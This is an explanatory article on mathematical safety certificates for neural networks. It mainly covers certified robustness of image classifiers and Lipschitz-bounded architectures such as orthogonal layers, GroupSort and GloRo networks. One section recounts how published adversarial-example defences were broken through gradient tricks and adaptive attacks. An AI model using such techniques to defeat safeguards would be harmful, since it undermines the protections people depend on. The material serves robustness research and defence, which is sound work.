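# Safety certificates for AI systems and what they can promise for deployed models

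## What a safety certificate for an AI system states

A safety certificate for an AI system is a checkable statement that a given model, or a system containing one, has a stated property over a stated range of conditions. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and the property is usually that small changes to a picture do not change its class. The subject grew out of a security problem that two research groups described independently in the early 2010s. Someone who knows how a classifier works can change the class it assigns to a picture by making alterations too slight for a person to notice. Researchers have since extended certificates to regression, reinforcement learning and control systems. They disagree about which kind of certificate is worth having, and some doubt that any kind makes a deployed system secure.

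*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, and a classifier whose design limits how fast its scores can change. The classifier's certified radius for that photograph, the distance within which its prediction provably cannot change, is about 0.24. The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each). If those run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a change of size 0.24 could shift one number by about a quarter of its range, or every number by about 0.004, roughly one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The certificate covers both of these changes and every other change within the radius, without anyone having to test them.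 An ordinary network, a ResNet-56, changed its label for the same photograph after a shift of about 0.07.

### From one picture to a test set

The picture that fooled the ResNet-56 is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong output. Proving anything about such changes requires a definition of "slightly". The threat model provides it by specifying the set of changes that one assumes an attacker can make. Researchers usually choose a norm ball, which contains all inputs within a given distance of one input. The ResNet-56 example uses Euclidean distance, called ℓ2. The main alternative, ℓ∞, measures only the largest change to any single number, so an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 0.03 at once. For an input of two numbers, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square.

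Researchers use the ℓ∞ ball partly for convenience. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) treats it as a common proxy for changes that people cannot see, which are hard to define formally. Researchers also tend to assume that the attacker has "white-box" access, meaning full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. This is the cautious assumption, because a guarantee that depends on secrecy no longer holds once the secret gets out.

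To see what a proof has to establish, look at how a classifier decides. It computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, write the certification problem as a search for the worst point in the ball:

minimise f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y its true class, j a rival class, f the scores and ε the radius. If the minimum is above zero for every rival j, the true class has the highest score everywhere in the ball, so the predicted label cannot change.

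For a linear classifier with two classes, the smallest input change that flips the label can be calculated by hand, and Raghunathan and colleagues start from that case. The lead of one class over the other is then a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Suppose the lead is 0.8 and the weights on two inputs are 3 and −1. An attacker who may move each input by at most 0.1 can reduce the lead by at most 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4, which leaves 0.4, so the label does not change. The lead reaches zero only when the attacker may move each input by 0.2, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is 0.2. This bound is exact because lowering the first input by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.2 uses up the whole lead. A deep network has no such formula, and approaches to certification differ largely in how they find a lower bound on that minimum when they cannot compute it directly.

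A certificate of this sort covers one input, so researchers evaluate a whole model on a test set. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80 of 100 test images. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, is 80%. If the certifier succeeds on 55 of those 80 images at a given radius, the model's certified robust accuracy (CRA) at that radius is 55%. CRA is the share of all test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. A CRA figure can't be interpreted without its radius, and at radius zero it equals the clean accuracy. Some of the 20 misclassified images may also have certificates, since a stable prediction can be wrong, but these don't count toward CRA.

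The certifier could not settle 25 of the images that the model classified correctly, and some of them may be robust. Suppose an attack program finds adversarial examples for 15 of the 25. Ten stay undecided, so the true robust accuracy lies between 55% and 65%. Li and colleagues likewise describe attacks as estimating robust accuracy from above and verification as estimating it from below. A published CRA is thus a lower bound, and a low CRA can reflect a fragile model or a weak proof method.

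### Sound, complete, and the difference between verifying and certifying

How far anyone can rely on a proof method's output depends on its soundness and completeness. A sound method never certifies a false statement, and a complete one always settles the question with a proof or a counterexample. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), soundness rules out missed violations and completeness rules out false alarms. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that returned "unknown" for every input would be sound but useless. A program that approved every input would raise no false alarms, but its approvals would be worthless.

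In practice, people give up completeness and keep soundness because exact answers take too long to compute for large networks. The 25 images in the example remain unsettled because the method is incomplete. An attack program, by contrast, can show that a model is not robust by finding an adversarial example, but if it finds none, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor.

The literature does not use the words "verification" and "certification" consistently. In the usage of Brau and colleagues, verification checks whether a model's prediction is stable within a given radius of an input. Certification takes only the input and returns a radius within which the prediction is stable. A complete verifier can also find such a radius by repeated halving. If the model passes at 0.2 and fails at 0.4, the verifier tests 0.3, and continues until the gap is small enough. This takes many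 runs of a slow program, and networks designed for certification are appealing partly because they give a radius at once.

Brau and colleagues also stress that robustness and certifiability are independent. Training on heavily altered copies of the data may make a model hard to fool without providing a way to prove it. By contrast, one can always compute a linear classifier's radius, but the radius will be tiny if the classifier's margins are small.

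### Four questions to put to any certificate

Two certificates with the same name can guarantee very different things. Useful points of comparison are the model or system covered, the property guaranteed, the conditions under which it holds, and the level of confidence. The precise statement of the property is called the specification. The certificate for the CIFAR-10 photograph covers one particular trained network and guarantees with certainty that the label stays the same for all pictures within a Euclidean distance of 0.24 of the photograph.

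Certificates differ most in the conditions they cover. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) separates random disturbances of the input from disturbances designed to fool the model, and a guarantee against the first kind need not hold against the second. For a vehicle or an aircraft, the relevant conditions include more than the images within a fixed distance of a given image. They form the operating domain, the range of conditions in which people intend to use the system and for which they claim its guarantee.

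Some certificates come with a confidence level because the methods that compute them draw random samples, and an unlucky draw can produce a false certificate. Li and colleagues require such a method to withhold the certificate when an input is not robust, with a probability fixed in advance, such as 99.9%. This probability refers to the method's own random draws, not to the chance that an attacker will fail or the share of inputs on which the model is safe.

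| Kind of guarantee | Which model or system | Which property | Over which conditions | With what confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, by design | A network built with a known limit on its sensitivity | Unchanged label | A norm ball around the input | Certainty |
| Deterministic, by later proof | A finished network | A formal relation between inputs and outputs, often an unchanged label | A norm ball or another defined set of inputs | Certainty where the proof succeeds |
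| Statistical | For example, a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input (randomized smoothing) | Unchanged label | A norm ball around the input | A high probability, fixed in advance |
| System-level | The model together with sensors, controls and surroundings | The system stays out of unsafe states | The operating domain | Certainty or a probability, given a model of the surroundings |

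System-level guarantees come from control engineering. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a small drone that must not hit the ceiling. Engineers define a set of safe states and try to show that the drone never leaves the set once it is inside. The specification therefore covers the drone's physical behaviour. Even if the perception network were certified for every camera image, the drone might still hit the ceiling, for instance because the controller reacts too late.

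The word "certificate" also has an older, institutional meaning, which the four questions help to distinguish from the mathematical one. When the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft, or the Food and Drug Administration clears a medical device, an institution vouches that a product has met its requirements, based on a mix of tests, clinical trials, documents and expert judgement. *Science of Safe AI* lists several standards and guidance documents of this institutional sort for AI, including UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles and the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST. Readers of an institutional certificate rely on the competence and honesty of the body that issued it, whereas readers of a mathematical certificate can, in principle, repeat the computation and need not trust the issuer.

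An institutional certificate covers more than a mathematical one, however. An auditor can ask whether a manufacturer has considered the right hazards, or whether its staff know what to do when the system fails, and nobody has a formula for either. A proof covers only its specification, so a regulator could accept it as one item in a larger file but would still have to assess the rest. Because both are called certificates, buyers can easily mistake one for the other. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) worry about this confusion in *Position*, because a company that hears "certified" may conclude that it needs no other protection.

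### Why researchers went looking for proofs

The demand for mathematical certificates arose after a series of defences failed. Attacking a neural network takes little computation. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the picture most increases the model's error, takes a step that way, and repeats while staying inside the ball of allowed changes. From about 2014 researchers proposed many defences, and the usual evidence for a defence was that the known attacks failed against it.

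Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested that evidence in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined the nine papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without offering a proof. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence stopped the gradient from guiding attacks but did not remove the adversarial examples. New attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, in each case under the threat model stated in the original paper.

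One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, shows how this happens. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This is a step function of the pixel value, flat almost everywhere, so it has no useful gradient. Combined with training on adversarial examples, the encoding had scored 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value. Athalye and colleagues ran the model as usual but replaced the steps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. That was worse than the same kind of adversarial training without the encoding, which kept 47%.

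Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack that covered many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over the random choices.

The study showed that a failed attack is weak evidence for a defence, since the defender has to show that no attack can succeed and a single success refutes the claim. It does not show that every defence without a proof fails. The two papers that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not overturn their claims. The study also does not show that certificates work, because Athalye and colleagues left out two defences that came with proofs.

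Published defences kept failing even after testing improved. By 2020, researchers normally evaluated a defence with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen further defences from leading conferences, whose developers had all attempted such an evaluation. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that later attacks have bypassed over 50 published defences. It also predicts fewer such refutations for large language models, because attacking them costs more than most outside researchers can afford. If that is right, the absence of published successful attacks will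 be even weaker evidence of robustness for language models than it was for image classifiers.

In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues asked, "Can we somehow end this arms race?" Their defence was one of the two with proofs that Athalye and colleagues had set aside. Raghunathan and colleagues argued that training against attacks relies on a lower bound on the possible damage, because any particular attack may miss the worst point in the ball. A model can therefore look good simply because the attack was weak. They computed an upper bound instead. If the true class still scores highest under that bound, no attack within the ball can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Computing the worst case exactly was impractical at the time because it could take hours for a single example, even on networks with a few hundred hidden units. Their bound was looser but fast enough to use during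 training, so they could train the network for provable robustness as well as accuracy.

"Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples" (2018) presents a certificate for a network with one hidden layer that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images. The certificate guarantees that no attack which changes each pixel value by at most 0.1 can push the test error above 35%, which is a certified robust accuracy (CRA) of at least 65%. This was a poor result on an easy image recognition task, but it was a new kind of claim. An empirical evaluation can show only that no failure was found, while certification aims to prove that none exists within stated bounds.

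The bounds are a matter of choice. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, regard robustness inside a norm ball as necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier, since a real attacker need not stay inside the ball. They call achieving this robustness a "toy" problem that is still largely unsolved after a decade of work.

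## The case for building Lipschitz bounds into the network

Advocates of Lipschitz-bounded networks restrict the layers before training starts, so that the network's scores cannot change faster than a known rate. That rate gives every prediction a certificate covering a norm ball around the input. Brau and colleagues argue for this approach largely on computation time. Complete verification is NP-complete for ordinary networks, meaning that every known method can take exponentially long as the network grows, and randomized smoothing takes many runs of the network for each picture. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs only one forward pass, the single run through the layers that classifies the picture anyway. Its certificate is deterministic, and the known rate holds for every input, including pictures that users submit years after training.

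### From a margin to a radius

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Write F(x) for the list of class scores that a network computes for an input x. A number L bounds the network's sensitivity if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest such L, but any valid L will do for a certificate. When both distances are Euclidean, the prediction at x cannot change within

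certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

To prove this, suppose an attacker changes x by δ. The scores then change by a vector v of length at most L·‖δ‖. For a given length, v shrinks the gap between the winning class and a rival most when it lowers the winner's score and raises the rival's by the same amount a. Since a² + a² = ‖v‖², a is ‖v‖/√2, so the gap shrinks by at most 2a = √2·‖v‖, which is no more than √2·L·‖δ‖. Every rival's score starts below the winner's by at least the margin, so no rival can overtake the winner while √2·L·‖δ‖ is smaller than the margin. Dividing the margin by √2·L gives the radius. If ℓ∞ is used to measure changes to both pixels and scores, each score can move by the full L·‖δ‖, so the divisor becomes 2L.

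The argument holds however the network was trained and wherever x lies. The only difficult step is establishing L, and one value of L works for every input.

If a 1-Lipschitz network (L = 1) gives a picture top two scores that are 0.34 apart, the certified radius is 0.34/1.414, or about 0.24, which is the figure for the CIFAR-10 photograph in the opening example. Researchers usually report CIFAR-10 results at fixed radii such as 36/255 (0.141) and 72/255 (0.282). This picture is certified at 36/255, which requires a margin of about 0.20, but not at 72/255, which requires about 0.40.

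Setting L = 1 is a convention. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both the margin and L by 10, so the radius stays the same. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) set L to 1,000 in one experiment in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* and increased the target margins in proportion.

The radius is a lower bound on the distance from x to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. The bound is exact if the gap between the scores closes at the maximum permitted rate all the way to that surface. If the gap closes at half that rate, the true distance is twice the certified one. A designer therefore wants scores whose slope reaches the permitted limit without exceeding it.

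### Why an ordinary network gets a useless certificate

Nearly every feed-forward network satisfies the Lipschitz condition for some L, the main exception being networks with attention layers, which language models depend on. The theorem therefore applies to an ordinary image classifier too, but the size of L is a problem.

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function called an activation. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and never magnifies a difference. The matrix can magnify differences, but by no more than its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. If one layer magnifies changes by at most a and the next by at most b, the two together magnify them by at most ab. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove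 this rule and derive exact constants for common activations. For the sigmoid, they find 1/4, where earlier papers had used 1. Such an overestimate makes a certificate smaller than it could be but never false.

The layers' constants multiply, so the bound grows quickly with depth. Twenty layers with a spectral norm of 1.5 each give a bound of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. Even a large margin of 10.2 then certifies a radius of only 10.2/(1.414 × 3,325), or about 0.002. The certificate is correct but has no practical use, because that radius is roughly half a brightness step in one colour value of one pixel.

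The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly exceed the network's true constant. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) measured the gap on toy networks with two inputs, few enough to find the steepest slope by searching a fine grid. The product was 33 with four layers, compared with about 6.6 from the grid search, and 19,248 with ten layers, compared with about 17. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, the product was 36 million.

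The product is exact only when the direction each layer stretches most, after its activation, lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. In trained networks these directions tend not to line up. Scaman and Virmaux calculate that if they were random, and each matrix stretched one direction far more than the others, every activation layer would cut the real constant by a factor of about π. With five linear layers and four activations, the product would be about 100 times too large. Their improved method, which accounts for misalignment between neighbouring layers, lowered the AlexNet bound to 5.45 million and the ten-layer bound from 19,248 to 2,463, which is still more than 100 times the slope that the grid search found.

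The exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. The slope of a ReLU network at a given input depends on which units are active there, and n units can form up to 2ⁿ patterns. Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the exact Euclidean constant is NP-hard even for networks with two layers of weights, by showing that a fast method would also solve a standard optimisation problem that computer scientists believe to be intractable. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), even guaranteeing an estimate within any fixed factor of the true constant is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks. These worst-case results don't rule out good estimates for particular networks.

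A better estimate of the ordinary network's Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem, because the network is steep. On the CIFAR-10 photograph that Brau and colleagues used for comparison, their ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, and a shift of about 0.07 reduced it to zero. That is an average slope of about 146, so no valid L for that network can be below about 103, and no sound certificate could have exceeded 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz model's label was safe within a radius of 0.24, more than three times that distance, although this radius corresponds to a margin of only 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

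Shrinking the layers after training does not help either. Dividing each of the twenty matrices by 1.5 (and adjusting the added constants to match) brings L down to 1, but in a ReLU network it also divides every score, and so the margin, by 3,325. The limit on L must apply during training, so that the search for large margins covers only networks within that limit.

### Keeping every layer at 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and this bound requires no estimation. The natural building block is an orthogonal matrix, which satisfies WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, since ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx = ‖x‖². An ordinary gradient step usually makes the matrix no longer orthogonal, and methods differ in where they restore orthogonality.

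Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty of (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss for each weight matrix W. The penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step on this penalty, with a suitable step size, is the same as one round of an older algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. Each round changes every stretching factor s of the matrix to s·(1 + (1 − s²)/2). A factor of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one round and 0.995 after two, and after three it is within 0.0001 of 1.

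Convergence is fast, but every training step disturbs the matrix, and running enough rounds each time would take too much computation. The weight matrices in Parseval networks therefore end up only close to orthogonal, with no strict Lipschitz bound. The deviation may be small. If each of twenty layers had a norm of 1.01, L could be as high as 1.22, and the certified radius would be 18% smaller than with L = 1. But the certificate has to use the measured norms, because one that assumed L = 1 would be false.

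Most research parameterizes the weights so that they always stay within the permitted set. The training algorithm adjusts a free matrix θ, and the network uses Φ(θ) as its weights, where Φ is a fixed formula whose result always has a norm of at most 1. Ordinary gradient descent works on θ. After training, Φ(θ) can usually be computed once and stored, and the network then runs as fast as any other.

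The matrix exponential is one such formula. Let A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that exchanging its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry (Aᵀ = −A). Let W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … The transpose of W is exp(Aᵀ) = exp(−A), which is also the inverse of W, so WᵀW = I for every θ.

For example, suppose θ has rows (0.7, 0.1) and (0.6, −0.2). Subtracting the transpose gives A with rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0). Then A² is −0.25 times the identity, and the series sums to a rotation by 0.5 radians, with rows (cos 0.5, −sin 0.5) and (sin 0.5, cos 0.5), or about (0.878, −0.479) and (0.479, 0.878). It takes the vector (3, 4) to about (0.72, 4.95), and both have length 5. A gradient step on θ can change the angle of rotation, but the output will still have length 5.

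The Cayley transform also builds an orthogonal matrix from A, but uses a matrix inverse instead of an infinite series: W = (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹. With the same A, it gives a rotation by 0.49 radians. Luo and colleagues note that it cannot produce orthogonal matrices that exactly reverse some direction.

Other formulas give up exact orthogonality to save computation. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, proposed AOL, which only rescales the columns of θ. It divides each column by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of θᵀθ. For θ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the sums are 2 and 3, and the rescaled matrix has rows (0.707, 0.577) and (0, 0.577). Its largest stretching factor falls from 1.62 to exactly 1, so the bound holds, but its other factor is 0.41, so it shrinks some directions considerably.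 Prach and Lampert found that training tends to make the weights nearly orthogonal, which is why they call the layers "almost-orthogonal".

SLL layers, which *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) introduced, include the activation in the construction. They belong to the family of residual layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. An ordinary residual layer x + G(x) can have a constant as high as 1 plus that of G, so a stack of them can be steep. The SLL layer subtracts a correction of a particular form:

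x − 2θD⁻¹σ(θᵀx + b)

Here σ is ReLU, b is a list of constants and D holds scaling factors like those in AOL. The correction is a gradient descent step on a convex function. If the step is short enough, it cannot move two points further apart.

Convolutional layers, the standard layers for images, are harder to make orthogonal. They slide a small grid of weights, often three by three, across the image, and making the grid orthogonal does not make the whole operation orthogonal. A Fourier transform solves this by splitting a convolution (with wrap-around at the edges) into a small matrix for each spatial frequency, which the Cayley transform or a similar map can then make orthogonal. Even after training, the layer has to apply the Fourier transform to its input and then invert it. Another design, SOC, computes the exponential of the convolution itself as a truncated series. It has to repeat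 this for each input, so a forward pass takes more computation than in an ordinary network of the same size.

**Optimization on the orthogonal manifold.** Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all matrices, and an optimizer can be designed to stay on it. Starting at an orthogonal W, it takes the ordinary gradient and removes the part that points off the surface. It then moves along the surface, for example to W·exp(−αS), where α is the step size and S is the skew-symmetric matrix that describes the remaining direction. Since exp(−αS) is orthogonal, the product is too. For two-by-two rotations, the surface is a circle and the update changes the angle. The network is an ordinary one, with no added penalty or formula, and its weights are orthogonal at every step of training. However, these updates work on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of none that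 acts directly on convolution grids. LipNeXt, a 2026 design, avoids this difficulty by shifting parts of the image between multiplications by orthogonal matrices, since both operations preserve lengths.

Some researchers do not strictly constrain individual layers. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) notes that researchers train many networks of this kind with unconstrained weights because the constraints proved prohibitive, and it offers a more accurate bound for these networks than the product of the layers' bounds. The training loss must still keep L small.

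### Training for a wide margin

Training has to widen the margins, because a known L alone does not make the certificates large. A 1-Lipschitz network whose top two scores are always within 0.01 of each other certifies nothing beyond a radius of about 0.007. Let M be the true class's score minus the highest other score, so M is negative when the network is wrong. A test image counts toward certified robust accuracy at radius ε exactly when M exceeds √2·L·ε, and training can use a loss built around that threshold.

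The simplest way to do this is with a hinge loss, which for a training image with margin M equals √2·L·ε − M if that is positive, and zero otherwise. With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the threshold √2·L·ε is 0.20. An image with a margin of 0.05 then has a loss of 0.15, a misclassified image with a margin of −0.10 has a loss of 0.30, and an image with a margin of 0.34 has a loss of zero. Images that the network already certifies therefore stop affecting the weight updates.

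The more common choice adapts cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which converts scores to probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. The shifted version first subtracts an offset m from the true class's score, so the network has to win by more than m to do well. It also divides the scores by a number t, called the temperature, and multiplies the result by t. With two classes the loss is

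t · log(1 + e^((m − M)/t))

The temperature t determines how much the loss still penalizes a picture whose margin M already exceeds the offset m. With m = 0.20, the picture with M = 0.34 has a loss of 0.63 at t = 1 and 0.02 at t = 0.1. As t approaches zero, the formula becomes the hinge loss, which is zero here. A high temperature therefore keeps pushing margins up after they pass the offset. Brau and colleagues report that this improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy more. A network with a limited slope cannot give every picture a large margin, so the loss effectively determines which pictures get one. Later losses vary the offset between rival classes, or push less on images whose margins are already large.

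*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) builds the threshold into the classifier. Its GloRo networks have an extra class, ⊥, which means "no answer". When the sensitivity bound covers all the scores jointly, the score of ⊥ is the second-highest ordinary score plus √2·L·ε, the most that the runner-up could gain on the winner inside the ball. Suppose L = 1 and the scores are 2.00 for "cat", 1.66 for "dog" and less for everything else. At a radius of 36/255, ⊥ scores 1.86, so the network outputs "cat". At 72/255, ⊥ scores 2.06, so the network outputs ⊥. Any output other than ⊥ certifies the picture at the radius used.

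Training then needs no special loss, because ⊥ is never the correct label and ordinary cross-entropy treats an abstention on a training image as a mistake. The network can reduce the loss by widening the margin or by lowering L, which is computed from the current weights as the product of the layers' spectral norms. Leino and colleagues therefore do not require orthogonal layers. They estimate the norms roughly during training and compute them to convergence once at the end, and the validity of every certificate depends on that final computation.

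The additional class also changes what the certificate covers. The robustness described so far is local, meaning it concerns the ball around one input. No useful classifier can be locally robust everywhere, because some inputs lie next to a boundary between classes. Leino and colleagues call a classifier globally robust at distance ε if no two inputs within ε of each other receive different ordinary labels, though either may be labelled ⊥. A GloRo network built with radius ε/2 has this property. If two inputs at most ε apart were labelled "cat" and "dog", the point halfway between them would be within ε/2 of both. The first certificate would require the underlying network to classify that point as "cat", and the second would require "dog", which is impossible. The network therefore abstains in a strip at least ε wide between every pair of classes.

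This specification covers the whole input space, which a certificate for a list of test images cannot do. It does not limit how often the network abstains on real images, so a network that always abstained would satisfy it.

Earlier researchers had doubted that a single global L could work well. Certifying a picture requires only a local constant, the largest magnification inside the ball around that picture, which is never larger than the global one. Some ordinary networks are fairly flat near real images and very steep elsewhere. A global bound then weakens every picture's certificate to account for the steepest spot in the input space, even if no photograph would ever fall there.

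Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier has a local constant small enough to certify each picture in a finite set at radius ε, then another classifier gives those pictures the same labels and certifies all of them with one global constant. Pictures with different certified labels must lie more than 2ε apart, so the second classifier can place its boundary midway between the nearest pictures of different classes and use the distance to that boundary as its score. This score has a slope of 1 everywhere, so the local and global constants are equal.

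The theorem removes only an objection of principle. It concerns a finite set, such as the training pictures, which even a lookup table can classify correctly, and it doesn't show how well the constructed classifier would do on new pictures. Leino and colleagues caution that training may not find such a network, and that the computed bound may be too loose even if the true constant is small. They also limit their claims to Euclidean distance because they found the layer-by-layer product loose for ℓ∞. This is a real restriction, since many threat models use ℓ∞.

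### Can such networks express enough?

A further objection is that a network under these constraints may be unable to represent the functions that a good classifier needs. Some of this limitation is inherent in the constraint, since no 1-Lipschitz network can follow x² beyond x = 0.5, where the slope exceeds 1. The more serious worry is that the networks also cannot represent some functions that are 1-Lipschitz, in which case designers would lose more capacity than the robustness guarantee requires.

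The absolute value function shows that the worry is justified for one popular design. The function is 1-Lipschitz because its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. A small ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and the last layer adds the two numbers. Each layer has norm √2. If both are scaled down to norm 1, the network computes |x|/2. Its slope is half of what the constraint permits, so a certificate based on it would be half as large as it should be.

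Anil and colleagues proved a limit on plain stacks of layers in which every matrix has spectral norm at most 1 and the activation acts on each number separately and never decreases, as with ReLU. If such a network has slope 1 almost everywhere, it is linear. The network's slope is a product in which each layer contributes a factor of at most 1, so later layers cannot make up for a loss in an earlier one. ReLU loses the slope of every unit it sets to zero. To keep the full slope, every relevant unit must stay positive all the time, but then ReLU changes nothing and the network is linear.

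The effect also appears in practice. Anil and colleagues trained two networks on handwritten digits with the Lipschitz constant limited to 10, and the ReLU network reached only about 8. They also trained networks to reproduce cones of slope 1 in many dimensions. ReLU networks with 128 inputs and three layers scored 0.51, where a perfect fit scores 1.

Their remedy is an activation called GroupSort, which divides the units of a layer into small groups and sorts the numbers within each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of every vector and does not reduce the slope. With groups of two, a network can easily compute the absolute value. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting puts the smaller number first, and the last layer subtracts the first from the second and divides by √2. The result is |x|, and both matrices have norm 1. In the cone test, groups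 of two scored 0.87, compared with 0.51 for ReLU, and sorting a whole layer at once scored 1.00.

Anil and colleagues then proved that GroupSort networks with bounded weights can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, as closely as desired, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof of this universality theorem adapts the classical Stone–Weierstrass theorem. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function if it meets two conditions. First, the pointwise maximum and minimum of any two members must also belong to the family. Second, for any two inputs and any pair of output values that the slope limit allows, some member must take those values at those inputs. GroupSort networks meet the first condition because sorting two values gives their maximum and minimum.

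The theorem does not quite cover the networks that people use for Euclidean certificates. It bounds the largest row sum of absolute values in each hidden matrix, whereas orthogonal layers have a bounded spectral norm. The proof does not extend to the spectral norm because it stacks the matrices of two networks, and stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 can produce a matrix with a norm above 1. Anil and colleagues left the spectral case open, though in experiments they found no function on which such networks failed. The universality theorem also implies little about networks small enough to build. For inputs with d numbers and an error of at most ε, *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) gives a construction whose size grows like (2√d/ε) raised to the power d² − 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, that exponent is above nine million. This is only an upper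 limit on the size needed.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, showed that residual networks with ReLU are also universal for 1-Lipschitz functions with one output. The earlier negative result applied to plain stacks of layers, so ReLU alone was not the obstacle. With a single input, a residual layer that subtracts a correction, as SLL does, can compute x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has slope of magnitude 1 on both sides of zero. With two inputs and suitable weights, it can output the larger and the smaller of the two, as GroupSort does. This result helps explain why residual designs had already done well in experiments.

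Murari and colleagues' approximation theorem has gaps. Its first version puts no explicit limit on the matrix that carries the input into the hidden layers, and considers only networks that happen to be 1-Lipschitz as a whole. It does not show how to build such a network, and it does not cover the usual implementations, which do limit this matrix. They therefore prove a second version in which every part has an explicit limit. This version needs a width of only d + 3 units for an input of dimension d, or 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image, but it adds further constrained matrices between the residual layers and allows the depth to grow without limit. For networks with several outputs, they can show approximation but not that the approximating networks are 1-Lipschitz.

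In principle, this last gap is less serious than it looks for a ten-class classifier, because one could train a separate single-output network for each class. If every score is 1-Lipschitz, the difference between two scores changes at a rate of at most 2, so the certified radius is half the margin. Let each score be the distance to the edge of that class's region, counted as negative outside it. At a point whose distance to the nearest boundary is r, the highest score is r and the next highest is −r, so the margin is 2r and the certified radius equals the true distance. Ten networks need about ten times as much compute as one, and nobody has shown that a shared network can always do as well.

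*Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) proves that networks with one hidden layer can approximate every L-Lipschitz function while being L-Lipschitz themselves, provided that the limit applies to the network as a whole. The Lipschitz condition alone therefore excludes only functions that violate it. Limiting each layer separately can reduce expressiveness further, but designers do it because checking the whole network at once is NP-hard.

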